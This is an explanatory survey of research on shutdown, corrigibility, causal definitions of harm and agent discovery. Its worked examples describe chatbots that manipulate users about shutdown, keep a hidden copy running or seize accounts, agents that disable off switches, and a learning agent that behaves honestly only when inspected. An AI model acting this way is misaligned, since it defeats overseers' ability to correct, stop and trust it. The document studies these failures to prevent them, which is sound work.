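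In the chatbot example, half the users like talking to the chatbot and half don't. Those who like it ask it to continue, and the others ask it to shut down. Manipulation by the chatbot reverses both requests. The chatbot then obeys or does the opposite. If the conversation continues, users who like it get 1 and the others get −1. If the chatbot shuts down, everyone gets 0. A chatbot that obeys and doesn't manipulate anyone therefore gives users 0.5 on average.

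### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient, meaning that the agent and its subagents would certainly shut down if we set the request to "shut down":
$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$
2. It ensures vigilance, meaning that the person requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them, on average, than shutting down. If $i$ is the information the person has,
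$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0.$$
3. It is cautious, meaning that shutting down would leave the person no worse off than neutral on average:
$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

An agent can have a response incentive on a command even if it always does the opposite of what it is told, and the obedience condition rules this out. Vigilance describes the overseer's behaviour, but the agent has to bring it about, so the same policy can be shutdown instructable with one overseer and not with another.

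The main theorem is that the person's expected utility under a shutdown instructable policy is at least 0, which is the sense in which the agent doesn't harm them. To prove it, divide the situations in which the person might have to make a request into two groups. In the first group, carrying on would be worse than shutting down. A vigilant person requests shutdown there and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets what shutdown gives them. In the second group, whatever the agent does is at least as good for the person as shutting down. Taking both groups together,

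$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

where the last step is the condition of caution.

The guarantee covers only averages, and vigilance depends on what the person knows. Suppose a chatbot gives nine in ten users a benefit of 1 and the tenth a loss of 5, and no user can tell in advance which group they are in. Continuing is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on average, so a vigilant user needn't request shutdown, even if the chatbot knows who will lose and doesn't tell them. If it told them, they would shut it down and the average would rise to 0.9, but the definition doesn't require it to tell them.

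### How each condition can fail alone

In the table below, each of the last three chatbots fails exactly one condition. The bottom row extends Carey and Everitt's example. Its chatbot takes over users' accounts and charges fees, leaving every user 2 worse off. Anyone who shut it down would lose their accounts and end up at −4.

| What the chatbot does | Condition it fails | User who likes talking | User who doesn't | Average |
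|---|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't manipulate, obeys | none | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| doesn't manipulate, does the opposite | obedience | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| manipulates, obeys | vigilance | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| takes over accounts, obeys | caution | −1 | −3 | −2 |

In the second row, users make the right request and the chatbot ignores it. In the third, the chatbot does what they ask, but it has made them ask for the wrong thing. In the bottom row, the chatbot would shut down if asked. Users are right to let it continue, since −1 and −3 are both better than −4, but they are still worse off than if they had never used it.

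A chatbot that closes its window but leaves a copy talking also fails obedience, because $S$ covers subagents. Every conversation then continues, so the gains and losses average 0 if equal numbers of users like and dislike talking to it, and −0.2 if three in five dislike it.

A chatbot that always shuts down immediately passes all three tests in this example. The theorem concerns safety, so an agent can satisfy it without being useful.

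### Shutting down without being told

A chatbot can also serve its users well without obeying them. Suppose it manipulates users into asking it to stop when they like the conversation and to continue when they don't, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The conversation continues exactly when the user likes it, so the average is again 0.5. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned, meaning that the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, whether or not they request it.

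Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and any policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious has the same guarantee of non-negative expected utility. Shutdown alignment is also more practical because nobody has to watch the agent all the time. But the person has to rely on the agent to judge them correctly. If users learned to see through the manipulation and started asking for what they want, the chatbot would still do the opposite of what they asked, and their average utility would fall to −0.5. Users of the honest, obedient chatbot would still get 0.5.

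The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test for this kind of dependence, called non-obstruction. Roughly, an agent is non-obstructive if, even after people's values and behaviour changed, it would do at least as well for them as shutting down. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that accepting correction might be the only way to pass. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this, showing that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't make the person less vigilant. This result doesn't involve caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still pass.

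The theorem also shows why obedience has to cover requests that nobody will make. Carey and Everitt define a weaker version that covers only requests that can occur under the policy, which is enough for the guarantee about expected utility. But a chatbot whose users all like talking to it could meet this weaker condition while being disposed to ignore any request to stop, and users would discover this only after changing their minds.

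An agent that is uncertain about what people want is less able to do well without listening to them. Carey and Everitt show that a cautious, shutdown aligned agent must at least meet the weaker version of shutdown instructability if it doesn't always shut down, can reliably shut down when it chooses to, and never has enough information to rule out that a request to stop is right. Because it can't work out alone whether it should shut down, it has to let people give accurate instructions and then follow them.

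### Comparison with corrigibility

Researchers usually call a system that accepts correction "corrigible". Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term to AI safety in 2015 and listed four informal requirements. A corrigible system should tolerate and preferably assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds other agents.

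In a shutdown game, obedience covers the parts of this list that concern shutdown. The instruction must take effect, so the agent can't leave the off switch broken or a subagent running. Ensuring vigilance only partly covers the ban on manipulation. The agent can't talk people out of a shutdown they need, but it can manipulate them about other things if it does enough good at the same time. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power, and most people would not call that agent corrigible.

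Soares and colleagues also forbid *attempts* to manipulate, which is a condition on the agent's intentions, while shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt prefer the behavioural condition because evaluators can test it without knowing the agent's goals. However, an agent whose attempts at manipulation always fail could pass the test.

### Making an agent indifferent to the request

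An agent that earns reward only while it is running has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The oldest remedy is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The designers compensate the agent for the reward it loses by shutting down. If continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, the designers give it a reward of 10 when they request shutdown. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request.

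However, the agent now makes its first decision as if the shutdown request will never come. If it could finish its task sooner by disconnecting its off switch, or by building a helper that has no off switch, the compensation would give it no reason to refrain. So it will obey a request only if its earlier actions happen to leave it able to obey.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, fixes this. Let $R^N$ be the agent's normal reward and $R^S$ a reward for shutting down. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

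$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The agent prepares for both requests, but its score doesn't depend on which is more likely, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the request. Its objective is path-specific and ignores the path from the first decision to the request. With a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the agent is fully obedient, provided that some obedient policy exists. It therefore avoids building helpers that wouldn't stop.

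Neither method makes the overseer vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the overseer helps the agent with its task but sometimes stops the overseer from requesting a shutdown they want. Under both methods, the agent manipulates the overseer, whose average utility is −0.25. The agent has no incentive to change the request but changes it as a side effect, much as a recommender can agitate users without benefiting from their agitation. To prove that these methods lead to shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt have to assume that indifference results in vigilance and that the agent is cautious.

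### Agents that learn what people want

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer and maximise the person's utility, like the grid agent that went to its user for correction. This can give the agent a reason to defer. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a user likes talking gets an average utility of 0 if it carries on regardless and 0.5 if it lets the user decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in their "off-switch game" (2017), where an agent accepts shutdown as long as the person gives the best instruction.

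The agent has less reason to defer if people make mistakes. Suppose it is 90% sure that a user likes talking, and that users make the wrong request one time in five. Deferring is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ on average, but carrying on regardless is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. After a request to stop, the agent carries on because it still thinks the user probably likes talking. If its initial 90% estimate was wrong, the user can't correct the agent by asking it to stop.

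Private information can have a similar effect even when people are rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows which version its code is for. The user can learn something about the code from the assistant's decision to ask for permission, so the best policy may be to ask in some cases and act without asking in others.

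In Carey and Everitt's own counterexample, an operator prefers one of three options, and manipulation may shift the operator's report to the next option along. An agent that expects this shift manipulates the operator and then corrects for it, which gives an average utility of more than 2/3 if the shift occurs. If the operator still reports accurately, the agent changes a true report to a false one and the average is −2/3. An agent that didn't manipulate the operator and followed the report would average 2/3 in both cases.

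### Imposing the conditions directly

The last algorithm is Carey and Everitt's own. The agent maximises its ordinary reward but may choose only among policies that meet all three conditions. If any such policy exists, the one it chooses is shutdown instructable by definition.

| Algorithm | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | for requests that can occur, if the agent is still able to shut down | needs a separate assumption | needs a separate assumption |
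| Causal indifference | yes, if an obedient policy exists | needs a separate assumption | needs a separate assumption |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | not in general | not in general | not in general |
| Constrained optimisation | yes | yes | yes |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because the agent needs the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off switch, which protects people when designers get the agent's goal wrong. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. Other AI systems could help people stay vigilant by debating the merits of an agent's plan, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could promote caution. But vigilance has to hold with probability one, so Carey and Everitt expect some of these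 methods to fall short. Carey later wrote that the field still lacks a theory of how to give a system reason to supply the information its overseer needs.

Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple robot, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that, ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user.

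### Learning while a supervisor intervenes

A supervisor who watches a robot in training can override its actions instead of relying on it to obey, for example by stopping it at the edge of a road. The robot might then learn to avoid being overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm.

They compare four algorithms. Three of them keep a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate for the action that was actually carried out towards

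$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards and $s'$ is the next state. The algorithms differ in their choice of the next action, $a'$. Q-learning uses the best action in the table. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action that the agent's policy picks. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that is carried out, which may be the supervisor's. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no table. It tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most.

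If a supervisor replaces a robot's dangerous action with an emergency stop, Q-learning records the bad result under "emergency stop". The estimate for the dangerous action doesn't change, and the estimates for earlier actions are calculated as if the robot's next choice will be carried out. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa takes future interventions into account but ignores the present one. The evolution strategy looks for the policy that gets the most reward with the interventions in place.

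They tested these predictions in three small environments. In the first, a supervisor may freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. In the third, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. The reward for honest work is 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, and cheating adds 1 in either task. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

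| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | What it does when a supervisor checks the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes | chooses the real task, tries to cheat and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes | chooses the real task, tries to cheat and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | chooses the simulated task and cheats |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no | behaves well in the simulation and cheats in the real task |

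The evolution strategy received the most reward in the third environment by learning to appear honest when inspected. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept getting caught are preferable because they make the fault in the reward obvious. An agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage to itself, which explains why it drinks the whisky. Designers can correct this in the whisky case by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one carried out, so that the algorithm treats drunkenness as part of the environment.

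These results concern only the incentive to avoid an override. The supervisor does the stopping, so the results don't show that an agent would obey an instruction to stop. They also don't show that the supervisor will be vigilant. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate value estimate for each state-action pair, so they might not carry over to large neural networks.

### Newer definitions of corrigibility

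*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from a different version of Soares and colleagues' requirements. The agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent the request or seek its own shutdown, must build only agents that do the same, and must otherwise pursue its goal. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which cover waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for acting without approval.

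Nayebi proves that the best policy is then corrigible in a one-step off-switch game, and that small errors in learning the scores make violations only slightly more likely. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that, unlike the original off-switch game, this approach doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem because Nayebi's definition of corrigibility doesn't include vigilance or caution. Under his definition, an agent that always asks for permission is corrigible even if its overseer approves everything, including harmful plans. To prove that his agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless, and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. The two accounts agree on what is sufficient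 for safety, but Carey and Everitt make the agent responsible for the overseer's vigilance.

Nayebi's truthfulness score doesn't close this gap. The agent gets the full score if every statement it makes is true, so it also gets the full score for saying nothing. A silent agent could leave its overseer without the information needed to refuse a bad plan.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's existing goal instead of adding new ones. An agent that accepts shutdown gets the reward it predicts it would have got by refusing. As with utility indifference, this removes the agent's reason to resist, and developers can apply the method to any goal. But it doesn't guarantee that people ask for shutdown at the right time, or that shutdown does no damage. The paper mentions both as further requirements from Carey and Everitt's work.

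The definitions differ on whether an agent may bring about its own shutdown. Nayebi penalises an agent that turns itself off, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem also forbids agents from trying to cause a shutdown request. Otherwise an agent might misbehave just to make people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this ban, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's definition also allows agents to cause shutdown requests, since a vigilant person may request shutdown more often than necessary. It even allows an agent to manipulate someone into being vigilant, as long as the agent does enough good to outweigh the harm.

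*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also lets its requirements depend on circumstances, since the right response to a request may vary. Suppose an operator tells the system that runs an electricity network to stop during a storm. If stopping at once would black out a hospital, an exception for such circumstances would let the system refuse. Carey and Everitt's definition allows no exceptions to obedience, so a system that meets it must make sure beforehand that stopping does no harm on average, for instance by keeping a human crew ready to take over.

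## Harm, a concept with rival definitions

Carey and Everitt's shutdown guarantee is that people end up, on average, no worse off than a neutral level. A doctor could meet that standard while killing some patients who would otherwise have lived, if she cured enough others. Most people would still say she harmed the ones who died. Harm in this sense concerns what someone's act did to a particular person, and two groups of researchers have used causal models to define it in incompatible ways.

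### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is the most widely accepted definition among philosophers, and its defenders include Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put it into a structural causal model. "Without it" is vague, because something else has to happen instead, so they compare the act $a$ with a default action $\bar a$ that the modeller chooses. If the act led to outcome $y$, the harm is

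$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a,y)\}.$$

The harm $h$ is the utility the person lost compared with the default, averaged over what we don't know about their case. Cases where the person would have been worse off under the default count as zero, so they can't cancel the losses in other cases. The expected harm of an act is the average of $h$ over its possible outcomes.

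In Richens and colleagues' main example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but the researchers say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Their model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients die after treatment 1 only if they are resistant to it and would not have recovered untreated, so treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills only the allergic patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

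| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Net gain in recovery rate | 30 points | 30 points |

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default. An agent that maximises average utility therefore treats one death it causes as cancelled by one extra life it saves, and has no preference between the treatments.

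A randomised trial couldn't separate them either, since it would measure only the recovery rates, which are 50%, 80% and 80%. If everyone with the allergy would have died untreated, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If they would all have recovered untreated, it would harm 20% of patients. The trial would give the same figures in both cases. The 10% figure assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated. As with the two towns and their lawns, the amount of harm depends on the functions and noise terms.

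### Objectives that ignore causes

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility, where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and give her $80 back. By default, the assistant leaves the investment alone.

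An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, because the trade does not reduce the variance of the market. It would sooner cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if $\lambda$ is about 12 or more, but gambles if $\lambda$ is lower. A $\lambda$ of 12 means that it weighs a dollar of harm 13 times as heavily as a dollar of benefit.

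Building the aversion into an ordinary objective, for instance with a larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2, avoids counterfactuals and works for the patients described above, but it can fail for others. Suppose the agent moves to another population with the same recovery rates, where treatment 1 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, and treatment 2 fails only those who would have died anyway. The agent's data look the same as before, so even after retraining on the new patients it still chooses treatment 1, which now does needless harm.

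Richens and colleagues prove that for every objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an optimal policy may do more harm than an alternative that is at least as good on average. The proof needs a default action and two others, and the user's preferences among them must depend to some extent on how things turn out. If the objective is the user's own utility, one action besides the default is enough.

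The theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. Also, a harm-averse agent avoids the problem only if it has the right causal model of the new population. It can't get that model from outcome data that look the same in both populations, so it would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the allergy works. Without such evidence, the agent could use an upper bound on the harm, but here the bound is 20% for both treatments.

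Where a causal model is available, it can be possible to avoid much of the expected harm while losing little of the average benefit. Richens and colleagues used a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to clinical trial results. They counted a patient as harmed if the drug left their symptoms worse than no drug would have. A dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The calculation assumes that the same random factors would affect a patient at either dose, which no trial can confirm.

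### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from the fact that people speak of *causing* harm. They quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the concept "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. They think that the trouble lies in theories of harm that rely on causation without defining it. In their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

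1. The person's utility in the actual outcome is below a default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

The act *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Under actual causation, Suzy's rock is a cause of the broken bottle even though Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. To test for actual causation, we ask what would have happened under the alternative, but we may hold other variables at their actual values. In this account the default is a level of well-being, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action.

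The definition also lets us compare the act with any available alternative, which changes the verdict on the two treatments. With survival as the default level, a patient who dies after treatment 1 counts as harmed if treatment 2 would have saved them. This is true of 80% of those deaths, or 16% of all patients. Likewise, 80% of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have survived with treatment 1, which is again 16% of all patients. The two treatments therefore count as equally harmful unless the modeller compares each of them only with no treatment. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, acknowledges that its measure assigns some harm to treatment 1. Richens and colleagues object that drug safety isn't normally judged against the best possible choice for each patient.

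### Preemption and failure to benefit

Preemption is one of the two kinds of case that have caused the most trouble for the counterfactual comparative account. In these cases, someone does damage that a second cause would have done anyway. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so by the simple account Alice didn't harm him. Such cases also matter in practice. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it.

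Both groups reach the intuitive verdict that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve took nothing. If Alice had also taken nothing, Bob would still have his clubs, so her theft caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same result with a path-specific version of their measure, which ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

Beckers and colleagues object that this method has no rule for which paths to ignore. Richens and colleagues reply that people do ask different questions. In one of their stories, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots a prisoner to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal model, but Alice seems to do harm only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore ignore the path through Eve in the first story and include the corresponding path in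 the second. By the rival definition, Alice harms her victim in both stories but strictly harms him in neither. The path-specific method fits intuition better here, but only because the modeller uses intuition to choose the paths.

The other difficulty is that the simple account treats a failure to benefit as harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than he would have been with them, so her decision counts as harm. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by treating keeping the clubs as the default action, and Beckers and colleagues avoid it by treating having no clubs as the default level.

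The accounts fail when the cases are combined. Suppose that Eve robs Bob, and that she wouldn't have dared if Alice had given him a club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default level must be above his actual outcome. But then Alice harmed him too, by keeping her clubs. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the situation, but Alice and Eve are in the same situation, so the same default applies to both.

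In another counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer doesn't, so a rescue could never have succeeded. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the soldier's death and as harm.

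| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals clubs that Eve was about to steal | harm, if we ignore the path through Eve | harm |
| Alice keeps her own clubs | no harm | no harm |
| Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob as a result | no harm | harm |
| The officer doesn't attempt a hopeless rescue | no harm | harm |
| Alice steals $1 from Bob, and Eve gives him $1 out of pity | harm, if we ignore the path through Eve | no harm, if the default is what Bob had at first |

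Beckers, Chockler and Halpern concede in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), an expanded version of their paper, that actual causation "is not yet a fully solved problem". They discuss a simpler story in which an officer commands two soldiers, one of them a spy who always does the opposite of what he is told. Someone will shoot the victim whatever the officer orders. The officer seems to have caused the death if he gives the order to shoot but not if he holds back, although the two cases have the same causal structure. They reasonably set the problem aside because it affects every use of causation, but a definition of harm built on actual causation will change whenever the theory of causation does. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals in that theory.

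The definition is also hard to compute, since it requires a search through alternatives and sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect the models to be small enough for this not to matter, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses.

### Rankings that go in a circle

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) argues against choosing a treatment by counting the patients who would have done better on a different one. It describes three treatments for latent tuberculosis and ranks the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

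| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop an extensively drug-resistant form (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched treatments whenever the change helped at least as many patients as it hurt could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics hurt more patients than they help compared with no treatment.

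The measure by Richens and colleagues avoids the circle as long as the default stays the same. It accounts for how much each patient loses and gives each treatment a single score. But if utility equals rank in the example, all three treatments are equally good on average, and with any switch some patients lose as much as others gain. An agent with any aversion to harm would therefore keep whichever treatment was the default.

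Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility compared with the standard treatment. Trials can measure this without assumptions about how the same patient would have fared on each treatment. However, this definition loses the distinction that motivated the work, because the treatment that kills allergic patients scores the same as the one that kills nobody. The results also depend on the choice of utilities, which can put the three tuberculosis treatments in any order.

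### Choosing the default

Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is that the waiter gets one, so the diner harms him. In much of Europe, a tip isn't the natural default, so the diner doesn't harm the waiter. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that Alice would harm Bob by keeping the golf clubs if she were a shop assistant and he had already paid for them.

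The default can also hide a harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues object that if the guidelines set the default action, the doctor would count as having done no harm, because she took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison and isn't assumed to be harmless. The right baseline for measuring what the drug did to the patient is no drug.

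The list of available actions also matters. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence instead, which injures him less than the collision would have. If its only options were the fence and the collision, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob insists that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If alerting him is added as an option and he is right, the harm is strict. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the dispute would be about whether the default is to do nothing or to alert the driver.

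Some recent work chooses the baseline to suit its purpose. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) compares the decisions a person makes with an AI tool to those the same person would have made alone. If a doctor using the tool misses a cancer, the tool caused the error only if she would have found the cancer without it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers actions that are better on average than an alternative, and measures what share of people they leave worse off and by how much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the comparison to an AI system's own model of the world. It proves that observers of the system's behaviour can infer only approximately how much harm the system expects a decision to do relative to a default.

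Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their account, and they have a good case when the account is used to settle disputes. When a hospital's scanning software misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found, the family's default is the doctor's diagnosis, and the hospital's is the best available policy. They can agree on every fact about the software and see that they disagree only about which default to use.

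The freedom to choose a default is more worrying when a designer builds the default into a machine that will act on it. As with the baseline for impact incentives, if a company made its existing feed of political posts the default, a recommender that kept showing them would count as harming nobody. Someone has to justify the default using information that a causal model doesn't contain, such as what users have a right to expect.

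## When a system counts as an agent, and how goal-directed it is

The definitions of incentives, intention and deception all start from a model in which someone has already marked some variables as an agent's decisions. In the recommender's diagram, the post is the decision because the modeller marked it as one. A modeller who marks the wrong variables can reach the wrong conclusions about incentives, so a test for whether a variable is a decision would help.

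*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

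A rock is a problem for definitions that depend only on what a system actually does. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues defined agents as systems whose behaviour we can describe more briefly by referring to an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this may count a rock as an agent. The definition also works badly for simple systems, because a choice between two options already has a very short description.

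### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose three times in four and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse can't see it before choosing. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

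The causal graph is $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$, where $D$ is the mouse's choice, $X$ is its position and $U$ is its utility. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule that determines the variable from its direct causes. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde U$ is how often the cheese is on each side, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy.

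If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. The table shows how this probability changes with the ice and the cheese.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of finding it by going right | Chance of finding it by going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
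| 75% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 25% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 25% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

Changing either mechanism reverses the best choice, so a mouse that knows about the change will adopt a different policy. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ and from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Causal modellers usually assume there are no such arrows. For example, the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in two countries even if their altitudes differ. Agents are an exception because their policies depend on the mechanisms of other variables.

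The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. We can imagine putting it in the grid many times, with the ice changed in every round, and recording its policy once the policy settles. This differs from an ordinary intervention, such as carrying the mouse to the right-hand square in a single round, which it can't prepare for. The response incentive uses ordinary interventions, which leave the policy fixed.

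### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Mark an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ as terminal if $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ has no effect on anything else, but stops responding when $V$ has no effect on anything else.
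3. For every terminal arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, and label all remaining variables as chance variables.

Terminal arrows separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse found the cheese half the time wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ is not terminal and the mouse's position is only a means. The arrow from $\tilde U$ is terminal because utility has no effects to remove, and because the mouse would stop adapting to where the cheese is if its choice no longer affected its position. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision, its position a chance variable, and finding the cheese a utility.

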